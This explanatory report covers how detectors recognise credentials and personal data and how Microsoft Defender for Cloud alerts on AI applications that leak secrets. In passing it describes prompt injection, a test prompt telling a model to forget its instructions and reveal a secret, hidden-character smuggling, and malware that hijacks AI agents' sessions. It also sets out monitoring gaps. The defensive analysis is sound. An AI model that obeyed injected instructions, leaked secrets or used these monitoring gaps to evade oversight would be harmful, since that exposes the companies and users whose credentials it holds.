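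Other companies have also found hidden instructions on live websites. The security firm Forcepoint published examples in the same week as Google, and *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, also reports them. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for such attacks. None of these reports identifies a company that lost data to a hidden instruction.

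The firmer evidence of criminal activity involves simpler methods. Microsoft saw attackers abusing AI services that their owners had left open, including Mage AI. Other attackers use malware to search developers' computers for credentials. SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code, analysed a series of attacks that used Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through the software packages developers install. One version, Mini Shai-Hulud, stays on a machine by attaching itself to AI coding agents' sessions. It checks more than 80 environment variables and over 130 file locations where credentials are often stored, including credentials for Amazon's cloud.

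## How detectors recognise credentials and types of sensitive data

A detector that examines a chat reply, an email or a log has to recognise credentials from the text alone, whereas the Shai-Hulud malware finds them by checking where developers usually keep them. Recognising a key is easy when its issuer uses a distinctive format, but an ordinary password can look like any other word.

Detectors use seven main methods, and most products combine several of them.

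| Method | Input | Test | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix or pattern | Any text | Does part of the text have the format of a known credential or number? | The type and its position |
| Checksum | A number that fits a pattern | Do the digits satisfy a formula? | Pass or fail |
| Nearby keywords | A match and the text around it | Is there a word such as "password" within a set distance? | Higher or lower confidence |
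| Randomness | A string of characters | How varied are the characters? | A score to compare with a threshold |
| Trained classifier | A passage of text | Does the passage resemble labelled examples? | A category for each suspicious part |
| Known values | Text and a list | Does the text contain anything on the list? | The matching value |
| Issuer check | A suspected credential | Does the service still accept it? | Active, inactive or unknown |

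### Prefixes and patterns

Many services give their keys a fixed prefix. For example, the ID of an Amazon cloud access key may start with "AKIA", and keys for the email service SendGrid start with "SG." followed by runs of 22 and 43 characters. A programmer can describe such a format in a *regular expression*, a text pattern that software can search for in millions of lines. A match also identifies the issuer, so the security team knows where to revoke the key.

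A regular expression checks only a credential's format. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) notes that a rule for SendGrid keys also accepts strings that SendGrid would never issue. Rules can also miss correctly formatted keys. Mishra generated credentials from one scanner's own rules, placed them in different pieces of realistic code, and ran the same test on two other scanners. Two of the three missed some credentials because of small details in the key or the surrounding text. The scanners had passed their own developers' tests, which nearly always put the sample key in the same position. In some cases a more general rule caught the key but reported it as medium severity when the correct rating was high or critical.

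Looser patterns find more keys but produce far more false alarms. In *IssueGuard*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a set of GitHub issue reports, where developers report bugs and request changes. Their group searched the reports with 761 regular expressions and labelled the matches. Only 5,881 of the 54,148 matching strings, or about 11%, were real secrets. The others included placeholders, dummy keys and redacted values.

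### Checksums

Some numbers contain a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits so that computers can catch typing errors. Payment cards use the Luhn formula. *Sensitive information type REGEX validators and additional check*, a Microsoft documentation page, gives 4111111111111111 as an example of a test card number. The formula works on it as follows:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. This turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s. The other eight 1s stay the same.
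2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. There are none here.
3. Add everything up: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.
4. The number passes because 30 is divisible by 10.

Changing any single digit makes the number fail. If the last digit were 2, for example, the total would be 31.

A number can pass the test even if no bank has issued it. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit makes the number pass, so about one in ten random 16-digit order numbers will pass by chance. A detector can discard many of these by also checking whether the first digits belong to a card brand.

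The test number passes the formula, but according to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, the company's card detector does not flag numbers that financial institutions reserve for testing. A customer who tries out the detector with one of these numbers may therefore conclude that it is broken.

### Nearby keywords

A US Social Security number has nine digits and no check digit. US bank routing numbers, taxpayer numbers and many part numbers also have nine digits, so detectors search the surrounding text for a label such as "SSN".

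Some credentials have the same problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the credentials that its messaging service SNS can detect. For an AWS secret access key, the detector requires a phrase such as "secret key" nearby, because the key is a random-looking string with no fixed prefix. It needs no keyword for the four kinds of private key on the list. Files containing private keys normally have a standard header that identifies them.

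### Randomness

A detector can also look for strings that seem too random to be words. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the string that is a given character, and the sum covers each distinct character. The result is in bits per character. In "password", the letter "s" makes up a quarter of the string and contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Each of the other six letters makes up an eighth and contributes 0.125 × 3 = 0.375. The total is 2.75. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, and a random 32-character key written with the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f typically scores about 3.6. A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag the key but not "password", even when "password" is a real credential.

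The same detector would also flag many harmless strings. Software gives files, saved code changes, user sessions and web requests long, random-looking identifiers so that no two items share one. The fingerprint of a public file can contain the same mix of characters as a secret key. A better measure of randomness would not solve this, because the key differs only in that some service accepts it as proof of identity.

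Entropy also ignores the order of the characters. Microsoft's documentation uses "abcdef0123456789" written twice as an example of a 32-character key. The string is clearly not random, but it scores exactly 4, the maximum for that alphabet and more than most real keys, because all 16 characters appear equally often. Mishra found a similar mistake in practice, where a scanner's randomness rule flagged a line of code that listed the characters allowed in web addresses.

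Short strings can't score highly. An eight-character string can reach at most 3 bits, however unpredictable it is, so this method suits long machine-generated keys much better than passwords that people choose.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on labelled examples can use the text around a string to judge whether it is a secret. The one in IssueGuard, a browser extension that warns developers before they post a secret, checks strings matched by the 761 regular expressions. It passes each string and a 200-character window of surrounding text to CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code and English, and a final layer labels the string as secret or harmless. The classifier can reject a placeholder because the surrounding text reads like instructions, but it never examines secrets that the regular expressions missed.

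OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free model that can run on a laptop. It labels every token in a text in one pass, without needing patterns to pick out candidates (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). Its eight categories include names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle, end or whole of an item, and a 33rd label marks ordinary text. The model gives each token a probability for each label. A second step then chooses the most likely valid sequence of labels, so that the middle of an address cannot appear without a beginning. The user can adjust this step to find more items with more false alarms, or fewer of both.

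### Known values and issuer checks

A company that has a list of its sensitive data can search for those exact values, a method Microsoft calls *exact data match*. The company supplies a database, such as its customers' account numbers, and refreshes it from time to time. The detector can then find account numbers that have no distinctive format and ignore other numbers of the same length. It misses the account numbers of customers who joined after the last refresh. Names work less well, because a customer called Mark Price would match many unrelated sentences if the detector looked for each word separately.

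A more direct way to test a suspected credential is to send it to the service that issued it. The code-hosting service GitHub does this to see whether a secret still works, according to its *About validity checks*. It typically uses requests that only read data, and chooses ones that don't return personal information. For some types of secret, the issuer also reports who owns it.

The result is "active", "inactive" or "unknown". According to GitHub's *About evaluating alerts*, "unknown" can mean that GitHub doesn't support checks for that type or that the check failed, so a team should not assume the secret is safe. An inactive secret may also need investigation, because somebody could have used it before it stopped working.

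### Inside a Microsoft sensitive information type

Microsoft Purview, a group of data-protection tools, combines patterns, checksums and keywords in its sensitive information types. As Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* explains, each type has one or more patterns, and a pattern has four parts:

- The *primary element* is the main thing to find, such as a regular expression with or without a checksum, or a list of keywords.
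- *Supporting elements* are further evidence, such as the phrase "Social Security Number" or a date of birth.
- *Proximity* is the maximum distance between the two, in characters.
- The *confidence level* is low, medium or high.

The type for credit card numbers has two patterns. Both have the same primary element, a number of 14 to 19 digits that passes the Luhn test. The first pattern also requires a supporting element, either a card-related keyword or an expiry date, within 300 characters of the number. A match with this pattern has high confidence. The second pattern has no supporting elements, and a match has low confidence.

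The detector for Argentina's national identity number has only one pattern, which requires both eight digits in the right format and a keyword such as "DNI" within 250 characters. A match has medium confidence.

In Microsoft's example of a proximity rule, a Social Security number needs an account number, a name or a date of birth within 250 characters. A name that starts inside that window but ends outside it does not count. In February 2026 Microsoft announced that it had removed a looser form of this rule from its built-in types. *Removing support for relaxed proximity matching in out-of-box sensitive information types* (2026) warns that some text that used to trigger a detection may no longer do so. A drop in detections after that change would not necessarily mean that employees had become more careful.

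Each confidence level also has a number, which Microsoft's *Sensitive information type entity definitions* gives as 65 or below for low, 75 for medium and 85 for high. These numbers are not measured probabilities. The definition of the card type assigns 85 to one pattern and 65 to the other, and every match gets the number of the pattern it matched. A score of 85 therefore does not show that 85% of the high-confidence matches in a company's documents will be real card numbers.

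A high-confidence match can easily be wrong. The card type's keywords include "transaction", "reference number", "en route" (enRoute was a Canadian charge card) and "americano espresso", which looks like a machine translation of "American Express". If a delivery email contains a tracking number that happens to fit a card brand's format and pass the Luhn test, any of these keywords nearby would raise the match to high confidence.

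A company chooses the lowest confidence level a rule will accept, so a rule set to low also catches medium and high matches. The company can also set a different response for each level. Microsoft's *Create a custom sensitive information type using PowerShell* suggests blocking content when confidence is high and only sending a notification when it is low.

Microsoft also recommends setting a minimum number of matches, about five to ten at high confidence and 20 or more at low confidence. This makes sense for customer lists, where a single match is often a mistake or a minor leak, but it is poor advice for credentials, because one working key may be all an attacker needs.

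### Forty-one credential types in one

Purview has a bundled type called "All credentials", which lets a company detect credentials without selecting each kind separately. Microsoft's *All credentials sensitive information types* lists the 41 types in the bundle, and a match with any of them counts as a match with the bundle. To use it, the company must first turn on the advanced classification setting.

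Microsoft Purview's list of 41 credential types is narrower than its name suggests. Of these, 31 are for Microsoft's own products, such as Azure storage keys and database connection strings. Four are for Amazon, GitHub, Google and Slack, and six are general, such as "General Password" and "Client Secret / API Key". There is no separate type for keys from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, although keys for AI services often leak. A Purview customer would have to rely on one of the general types to catch those, or write a custom one.

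The general types are less precise because they can't rely on any one company's format. Microsoft's *Client secret / API key* matches strings of several lengths and character sets if certain words are nearby. One version is 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, near a word such as "key", "secret", "token" or "password". Another is 40 such characters near "token". There is no checksum, but other rules exclude placeholders and sample values, and Microsoft says the type matches real credentials "with reasonable confidence".

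A detector can recognise a SendGrid key by its unusual format, without any nearby words, and the security team then knows which company issued it. When a string matches only the general type, the team knows just that it may be some kind of key, and has to find out what it gives access to before revoking it.

The keywords could cause false matches especially in LLM applications, because their logs constantly use the word "token", the unit in which AI providers count and charge for text. A 32-character request ID next to a token count would fit both parts of the first pattern above, though Microsoft's other checks might still reject it.

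Surrounding text can raise the confidence of a general match. For its user name and password type, Microsoft lists a user name and password side by side as a medium-confidence example. The same pair with a database name in front is a high-confidence example, because it looks like a complete connection string. The only example for Microsoft's *General Symmetric key*, a type for random-looking encryption keys, has low confidence, so a rule that accepts only high-confidence matches would ignore a key like that.

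### Likelihood at Google, context at Amazon

Google's detector, Sensitive Data Protection, gives each match one of five likelihood levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". According to Google Cloud's *Match likelihood*, the level depends on the signals in favour of a match, such as a valid checksum, a distinctive format or a relevant word nearby. For example, a string that has both "@" and ".com" is more likely to be an email address than one that has only "@". Evidence against a match also affects the level, so a number that looks more like another infoType (Google's term for a type of sensitive data) drops to "unlikely".

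By default, Google reports every match rated "possible" or higher. Raising the minimum rating usually gives fewer false alarms but misses more real data. In Google's example of this trade-off, a document contains ten street addresses, and the detector reports five, of which four are real. Its precision is 4/5, or 80%, and its recall is 4/10, or 40%.

Google and Microsoft both let customers set a threshold, but their scales are not interchangeable. In Purview, a card number that passes the Luhn test but has no other supporting evidence gets low confidence. Under Google's descriptions, a number with a valid checksum but no strong context would be "possible" and would appear in the results by default.

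Amazon's filter for LLM applications, part of its Bedrock Guardrails product, relies more on context. *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes it as a machine-learning model that examines the user's message and the model's reply. AWS says that a string of digits could be an encryption key or a user ID, depending on the words around it, and that the filter works less well on single words and short phrases. Customers can add their own regular expressions for anything with a fixed format. They choose whether to block, mask or only report each type, but unlike customers of the other two companies, they don't set a minimum confidence.

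The warning about short phrases matters in a chat. If an employee asks the billing chatbot for a password and it replies with only the password, Amazon's filter has very little context for recognising it.

### Why a password needs context and a card number mostly doesn't

A card number contains much of the evidence a detector needs. It has a limited range of lengths, its first digits identify the card's brand, and nine out of ten random numbers fail the checksum. Keywords help remove the remaining false alarms. A password can be any string, including an ordinary word, so the only evidence may be the text around it.

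De Bourcy and colleagues measured how much surrounding text affects OpenAI's Privacy Filter. They generated about 1,200 short English examples that contained only a sensitive value, and about as many that put a description before the value, such as "This is my home landline number:".

| Category | Recall for the value alone | Recall with a description first |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% |
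| Person's name | 88.5% | 99.4% |
| Private web address | 83.5% | 94.2% |
| Account number | 79.7% | 100% |
| Secret | 36.1% | 70.8% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% |
| Date | 22.0% | 89.4% |
| Home address | 21.4% | 41.4% |

The model recognised only about a third of secrets that had no description. Adding a description helped it recognise more than twice as many phone numbers and four times as many dates. Putting the description after the value helped much less, raising recall for secrets only to 41.6%.

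In a conversation, the description may also be far from the value. De Bourcy and colleagues tested this with texts in which a person says that "marigold" will mean their electricity account number, talks about other things, and then gives the number for "marigold". The model missed the number more often as the gap grew.

Detection worked well for names in this test, but a detected name is not necessarily sensitive. In a company's documents, most names are on letterheads, in signatures and on distribution lists. For this reason, Larson and Leach (2026) left out names when they labelled sensitive data in a large collection of scanned documents for *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. They regard a name as a risk when it appears beside data such as a Social Security number or a date of birth.

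Many detectors can't make that distinction. According to *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025), Google's detector and Presidio, a free detector from Microsoft, treat anything that matches a known pattern as sensitive. Larson and Leach likewise found that four common detectors did not distinguish home addresses from business addresses.

A detector's default settings reflect its makers' definition of sensitive data, so it can also look inaccurate when testers use a different definition. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on invented legal questions and medical consultations in which only details about the person asking counted as personal data. Its precision was 41.4%, partly because it also flagged details about other people. After further training on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, its precision and recall were both about 96%.

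### Accuracy on ordinary documents and code

Larson and Leach provide one of the few recent comparisons of cloud detectors by people who don't sell them. They tested Presidio, Google's detector, Microsoft's Azure language service and Amazon Comprehend on 1,773 scanned documents, mostly from the archives of US tobacco companies. They first labelled the sensitive data by hand, then gave all four detectors the same OCR text.

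Presidio, Microsoft's free tool, found a Social Security number in 97% of the documents that contained one. Google found one in 93%, Amazon in 77%, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in 70%. The detectors often missed numbers whose label was too far away, such as in a column heading, and numbers with no label, such as one in brackets after a person's name.

Coverage was a bigger problem than recall. Larson and Leach recorded eleven types of sensitive data, but seven of them, including place of birth, religion and health status, had no support in any of the four detectors. Only Google's could detect dates of birth, and it found 82% of them. Larson and Leach did not measure precision, so a detector that flagged every nine-digit number would have scored very well. The documents also date from before 2007, and people probably label a Social Security number differently in a chat than on a typed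 form.

Presidio did much worse in other studies. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested it on conversations between maths students and tutors, where its recall was 74.7% but its precision was only 25.4%, because it mistook numbers in the maths for personal data. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, groups personal information by sensitivity. Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap is very large, although the grouping is rather unreliable, since agreement on the sensitivity levels was only slightly better than chance. Presidio seems to be good at finding numbers with a known format in ordinary documents, but its score there is a poor guide to how it will handle other kinds of information.

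The next table compares these results with tests of credential detectors. The figures are useful for comparing precision with recall, but not for ranking the products, because they come from different datasets.

| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | GitHub issue reports | 55.4% | 93.9% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Gitleaks | GitHub issue reports | 49.1% | 90.2% | Rahman and colleagues |
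| IssueGuard | GitHub issue reports | 92.5% | 92.9% | Rahman and colleagues |
| IssueGuard | 178 other GitHub repositories | 51.0% | 86.7% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Privacy Filter | Code containing credentials | 74.7% | 96.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring | 25.4% | 74.7% | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |

TruffleHog and Gitleaks, two widely used scanners that rely mainly on patterns, found most of the secrets in the issue reports, but about half of what they flagged was harmless. IssueGuard's classifier removed most of those false alarms. Rahman and colleagues built both IssueGuard and the test, and every string in the test had matched one of their regular expressions. The recall figures therefore don't count secrets that those expressions missed.

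IssueGuard's precision fell from 92.5% to 51.0% on the 178 repositories, which its makers chose at random from popular projects. The averages that Rahman and colleagues report imply that only about 2% of the candidate strings in those repositories were real secrets, compared with 11% in the original test. This explains much of the fall, because the same rate of mistakes produces more false alarms per real secret when secrets are rarer. The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that a detector flags, also roughly doubled, from 0.9% to 1.8%. With nearly 50 harmless strings for every secret, a rate of 1.8% is enough to make about half of all alerts false. A company's chat logs may contain an even smaller share of real secrets than public code does.

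Detectors often do best in tests their own makers designed. *SecretSifter* (2026), which describes another credential detector, acknowledges that its author developed several of the rules already knowing which kinds of credential existed in the organisation that supplied the test data. It therefore warns that the detector's recall may differ in other organisations.

Mishra also tested her own scanner, GitHub Autopilot, alongside TruffleHog and Gitleaks. It found all 400 artificial credentials but also flagged 17 of 700 harmless strings, while the other two flagged none of the harmless strings. She then ran all three on 292,527 lines of real code. In the three projects that were not her own, Autopilot flagged 10 strings, fewer than Gitleaks (12) or TruffleHog (27). All 10 were false alarms, and six came from the same sample database address in the documentation, which had the words "username"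 and "password" in place of real values.

TruffleHog found 67% of the credentials when Mishra put each one in its own file, and all of them when several shared a file. It never recognised an Amazon access key ID alone, but always did when the matching secret key was nearby, because it looks for pairs that it can check with the issuer. Mishra declined to rank the three scanners because each one either always found a given type of credential or never did. The 400 samples therefore amounted to only ten separate results, too few to show that any scanner was better.

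## What Microsoft Defender for Cloud reports about a leaked credential

When a detector finds a credential in a chatbot's reply, the security team still has to work out which credential it was and who has it now. Suppose the billing chatbot has just given someone a database password. An investigator needs answers to five questions:

1. What kind of data leaked? A database password and a customer's address call for different responses.
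2. Which particular item was it? The company may have forty database passwords, and replacing the wrong one leaves the leaked one working.
3. Which store did it come from? As long as the password stays on the wiki page, the chatbot can give it out again.
4. Which user and which application were involved? The user may be a thief, an employee with an innocent question, or the victim of somebody else's instructions.
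5. Where did the data go? A reply in an employee's chat window is usually less serious than a request to an unknown server.

Microsoft Defender for Cloud, the service that found the open MCP servers, can answer some of these questions for applications that companies build themselves on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft 365 Copilot has its own audit records. According to Microsoft's release notes, Defender's alerts for AI applications left preview on 1 May 2025.

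### How Defender observes prompts and responses

A company's chatbot usually runs on its own server and sends each prompt to a model that Microsoft hosts. Defender analyses the text inside Azure's AI service, so the company can get basic alerts without installing anything or changing the chatbot's code. According to a walkthrough on jeffreyappel.nl, a blog about Microsoft's security products, it makes no difference whether a prompt comes from a finished application, the Azure portal or a short script.

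Defender uses Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for prompt injection, and Microsoft's records of suspicious network addresses and websites. It also compares an application's activity with its past behaviour. This can reveal an attack whose prompts look harmless, such as what Microsoft calls a wallet attack, a flood of ordinary requests meant to run up the company's bill.

A monitor that analyses text at the model cannot directly observe what the application does with the response afterwards, such as displaying it, saving it or passing it to another program.

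Microsoft lists further limits. Defender scans only text, so it would not find a key in a screenshot that a user uploads, though it could find the key if the model's reply included it. The plan works in Azure's commercial clouds but not in Azure Government or the Azure service that 21Vianet operates in China. It also excludes Amazon accounts connected to Defender. The list price is $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens scanned, or $800 per billion.

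### What a company has to switch on

Turning on the plan gives a company alerts, but some of the evidence that can accompany them depends on separate settings or on the application's developer.

| Step | Who takes it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the AI services plan | An administrator of the Azure subscription | Alerts |
| Turn on user prompt evidence | The same administrator | Suspicious parts of prompts and responses |
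| Add user and application details to each model request | The application's developer | User identity, IP address and application name |
| Turn on data security for AI interactions | An administrator, with a separate Purview licence | Prompts and responses in Microsoft Purview |

Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services* describes prompt evidence as "suspicious segments" of the conversation. In a test on jeffreyappel.nl from the preview period, the tester gave a model a secret and told it not to disclose it. The tester then asked the model for its instructions, which raised no alert, and next told it to forget them and reveal the secret. Azure blocked this last message, and Defender raised an alert that identified the model and the Azure resource. The alert included the part of the prompt that Defender flagged as suspicious but not the rest of the conversation, so an investigator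 would need another source to see what led up to the attack.

User details are harder to get. A typical chatbot server sends every user's questions through its own Azure account, so Azure can't distinguish one user from another. The developer can identify them by adding a set of fields called UserSecurityContext to each request. Microsoft recommends including at least the user's ID and IP address, and suggests adding the application's name.

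All the fields are optional, and a request with a misspelled field name still succeeds. The chatbot keeps working, so the security team may not discover the mistake until an alert arrives with no user in it. The names are easy to misspell because Microsoft's explanation writes the user field as "EndUserId", while the Python example in Journey of the Geek's *Defender for AI and User Context* uses "end_user_id". Developers should copy the names from the reference for the API they use, then trigger a harmless test alert to check that the details appear.

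The fields also don't work with models that an application reaches through Azure's model inference API, even though Defender can raise alerts for those models. Where they do work, Defender relies on what the application sends. If a developer fills in the address of the company's proxy server by mistake, every alert will show the same IP address.

### The Contoso Outdoors alert

*New innovations to protect custom AI applications with Defender for Cloud* (Shiran_H, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, shows what an alert looks like when all of this is in place. In its example, a user asks a chatbot at Contoso Outdoors, a fictional company, for secrets and gets them because the chatbot has access to company data that contains them.

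The analyst who opens the alert can read the user's prompt and the model's response. Defender redacts the secret in the response but states what kind of secret it was. Shiran_H says this evidence rarely exists outside the alert. That is plausible, since Microsoft advises developers not to log full prompts or responses that contain sensitive data. Microsoft recommends recording a request ID, a session ID, a hash of the prompt and a cleaned-up sample of the prompt's first 80 characters.

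The application's name helps the analyst judge whether the response was normal. An internal tool for database administrators might have a good reason to display a connection string, but the Contoso chatbot isn't supposed to have access to company secrets.

The alert also includes the user's identity and IP address, so the analyst can contact the user if they are an employee, or block the account or address if they are an outsider. Shiran_H writes that Defender gets these details "directly from the application's API request", but doesn't mention that a developer must first add them to the request.

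Finally, the alert identifies the data store that the application used for this response. That makes it much less likely that the model invented a string that looks like a key, and it gives the analyst a place to look for the original.

Compared with the five questions, the alert does well on three and poorly on the other two:

| Question | What the alert contains | What the analyst still has to find out |
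|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | The kind of credential | What access it gives |
| Particular item | A redacted value | Which key it was |
| Store | The data store behind the response | The document or record that contains the key |
| User and application | User identity, IP address and application name | Whether the user meant to obtain the key |
| Destination | The user whose request produced the response | Whether the data went anywhere else |

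Microsoft chose this example for a product announcement, so it shows the most that an alert can contain rather than what a typical alert contains. Without the developer's extra fields, it would be missing most of the fourth row.

Cleaning up the data store also takes more work than the example suggests. Contoso's data store is a search service, which usually holds an index of text copied from other systems. The key may have come from a wiki page, a ticket or a configuration file, so the analyst has to remove it from both the original and the index. If the analyst deletes only the index entry, the key could return the next time the service reads the original.

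Learning about the search service is still useful because, as Shiran_H explains, ordinary administrative tools often don't show which stores an AI application draws on. Defender discovers the connection from the application's traffic and labels the search service "Used for AI grounding" in its map of the company's cloud. The team can then check who else can read from or write to that store. Full use of the map requires another paid plan, Defender CSPM, which looks for insecure settings.

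### Finding the key to revoke

If the alert identifies the secret as an Azure storage account key, the analyst knows which service issued it but still has to find out which key to revoke. A large company may have hundreds of storage accounts, each with two keys, and the redaction removes the easiest way to identify the leaked one.

Redacting the key in the alert limits further exposure. Prompt evidence is available in two Microsoft portals and in any partner products the company has connected. If the alert contained the full key, it would create several more copies that everyone with access to those systems could read.

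The rest of the response may be enough to identify the credential. If the model wrote "the password for the billing export job is" before the redacted value, the analyst knows whom to call. If not, the analyst can search the data store for credentials of that kind. A single match is probably the leaked one, but if there are twenty, the team has to narrow them down by what the user asked about or replace them all. Replacing them all may break programs that use credentials that never leaked.

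An employee who received the original reply can open it and say which system it mentions. Asking the chatbot the same question again could add the key to another conversation history. The chatbot may also retrieve different documents and give out a different key.

### Theft or accident

The alert for a leaked credential is "Detected credential theft attempts on an Azure AI model deployment" (AI.Azure_CredentialTheftAttempt). According to Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services*, a credential in a model's response to a user's prompt triggers the alert. Despite its name, the alert therefore does not establish that anyone intended to steal the credential.

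A new employee could trigger the alert by asking how to connect to the reporting database, if the answer is on a wiki page that includes the password. A developer could also trigger it by pasting in a failing command that contains a key and getting back a corrected version with the same key. The developer already had the key, but it is now in a conversation history where it doesn't belong.

anas_hadidi (2025), in *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts*, gives two usual causes. Either the model's training data contained credentials, or the prompt led the system to retrieve them from its tools or memory. Neither requires an attacker. The same post classes the alert as an "inversion attack", in which someone questions a model repeatedly to reconstruct what it memorised or how it works. That is a poor description of the Contoso case, where the secret came from a connected data store.

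The word "attempts" is also misleading because the model has already written the credential by the time Defender finds it. Microsoft describes the alert as a notification, not a block, and anas_hadidi recommends adding a separate output filter to stop such responses. Defender redacts the credential in the alert, but in the Contoso example the user had already received it. A security team should therefore treat the credential as exposed even if the user is innocent.

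Microsoft rates the leaked-credential alert as medium severity, but rates a connection from Tor, a network that hides users' IP addresses, as high. A team that handles alerts in order of severity could therefore investigate a harmless Tor user before a leaked production password. The team needs to set its own priority once it knows what the credential gives access to.

Microsoft's description doesn't list which credentials the alert recognises, so a company can't tell whether Defender would catch, for example, a DeepSeek key or a password that is also an ordinary word. The description also doesn't cover keys that employees paste into prompts, unless the model repeats them.

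### The alert for other sensitive data

Defender has also had alerts for sensitive data in general, such as personal records, but Microsoft has changed them twice. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI workloads (Preview)*, from 2024, lists the first alert, which notified the security team when a model responded with sensitive information (AI.Azure_DataLeakInModelResponse.Sensitive).

Such a rule suits a chatbot that should never handle personal data, but it works badly for a payroll assistant meant to show employees their own bank details, because every correct answer could raise an alert. Microsoft first rated the alert as medium severity, but the list on jeffreyappel.nl later showed it as low.

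In April 2025 Microsoft replaced it with a preview alert for changes in behaviour (AI.Azure_SensitiveDataAnomaly). Defender recorded which sensitive information types appeared in an application's responses and raised an alert when a new one appeared. The payroll assistant could keep showing bank details without triggering an alert, but Defender would alert the team if the assistant gave out a passport number for the first time.

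This approach needs a learning period, since every type is new at first. Microsoft said that the alert would not trigger for new applications or newly added subscriptions "for a certain period of time", but did not say how long. Companies therefore did not get this alert just after launching a chatbot, when they were most likely to discover that it could read too much. A leak during that period might also have become part of Defender's baseline for normal activity.

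The alert also checked only for new types of data, not for new people or larger amounts. If the payroll assistant normally showed each employee one bank account, an attacker who extracted a thousand accounts would not have introduced a new type. The old alert could have reported that theft, though possibly among many alerts for harmless replies.

Microsoft deprecated the newer alert on 13 May 2026. It gave no reason in the release notes and named no replacement. Afterward, Defender's documented alerts for AI applications still included one for credentials in responses but none specifically for personal data. Monitoring planned from an older guide may rely on an alert that no longer exists.

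### Reconstructing an incident from other alerts

An investigator who has only the credential alert knows that a key leaked but may not know why. Other alerts from the same application can help explain the leak.

| Alert | What triggers it | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance attempt (preview) | Questions that probe the model's instructions, abilities or safeguards | Low |
| Jailbreak attempt, blocked | A direct prompt injection that Prompt Shields stopped | Medium |
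| Jailbreak attempt, detected | A direct prompt injection that Prompt Shields noticed but did not stop | Medium |
| ASCII smuggling | Instructions in characters that people can't see | High |
| Anomalous tool invocation | An attempt to use a tool in an unexpected way | Low |

Shiran_H shows an incident in which Defender XDR grouped alerts for a jailbreak, a credential exposure and a wallet attack. Defender XDR is Microsoft's system for investigating alerts from computers, accounts and cloud services together. If the jailbreak came first and all three alerts involved the same user, an innocent question is unlikely to have exposed the credential.

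Prompt Shields may detect a jailbreak attempt without blocking it, because of the company's filter settings or low confidence in the detection, and the prompt can then still influence the model. A blocked prompt did not produce the leak, though a later one may have. A detected but unblocked attempt shortly before a key leaks is therefore much stronger evidence that a jailbreak caused the leak than a blocked attempt is.

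When an alert reports hidden text, the invisible instructions may come from a malicious user, but anas_hadidi notes that an innocent user may have pasted them unknowingly, or that a connected data source may have added them. If they came from a document, the user in the credential alert is probably a victim. Blocking that user's account would leave the document in place, and the next employee whose question retrieves it could trigger the same attack.

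A leak may be deliberate even if there is no jailbreak alert. A thief may get the key just by asking for it, and an injection that looks as ordinary as the EchoLeak email could get past Prompt Shields.

The tool alert is the most useful of these for finding out where the data went, because an unusual tool call soon after a leak may have sent the key out. Microsoft doesn't promise that the alert will include a destination address, so the investigator would still need the tool's own logs. Defender also has alerts for links in a conversation, but they cover only addresses that Microsoft already knows as phishing sites. Those would not include an attacker's newly registered server, nor Teams or Bing, which relayed the data in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

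### What Purview adds

Defender's alerts contain selected evidence about suspicious events. If a company connects Microsoft Purview, Purview can collect and store the prompts and responses from the company's Azure AI applications, including those that raised no alert. An investigator may then be able to read the messages before and after the leak.

Purview also classifies the text by sensitive information type, so a compliance team can still see which applications handle bank details or passport numbers. This partly makes up for the alert that Microsoft withdrew. Other Purview tools can look for risky behaviour by employees, search stored conversations for a legal case, and control how long the company keeps them.

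If the stored response contains the complete text, it may also help the investigator identify the leaked key. But Purview would then be another place from which someone could steal the key, so the company has to restrict access to these records at least as carefully as access to the original document.

Purview depends on user details even more than Defender's alerts do. Its data security policies for these applications work only when a request carries the user's Microsoft sign-in token or includes the user's details. Otherwise, the conversations appear only in Purview's audit log and in Activity Explorer, a screen for browsing recorded events. A developer who leaves out the optional fields can therefore weaken both products without causing an error in the chatbot.

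### Agents and the change of licence in July 2026

Coverage for agents has changed more than any other part of Defender's AI protection. In *Extending Defender's AI Threat Protection to Microsoft Foundry Agents*, danielavillarreal (2026) announced a free public preview of protection for agents that run on Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI software. The preview began on 2 February 2026 under the same Defender plan that covers chatbots.

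Microsoft's documentation from that preview lists twelve alerts for agents, including alerts for jailbreaks, hidden text and malicious links in a tool's output. None reports a credential in an agent's response. The closest is a low-severity alert for attempts to extract the agent's instructions, which could expose a key if a developer had put one in them.

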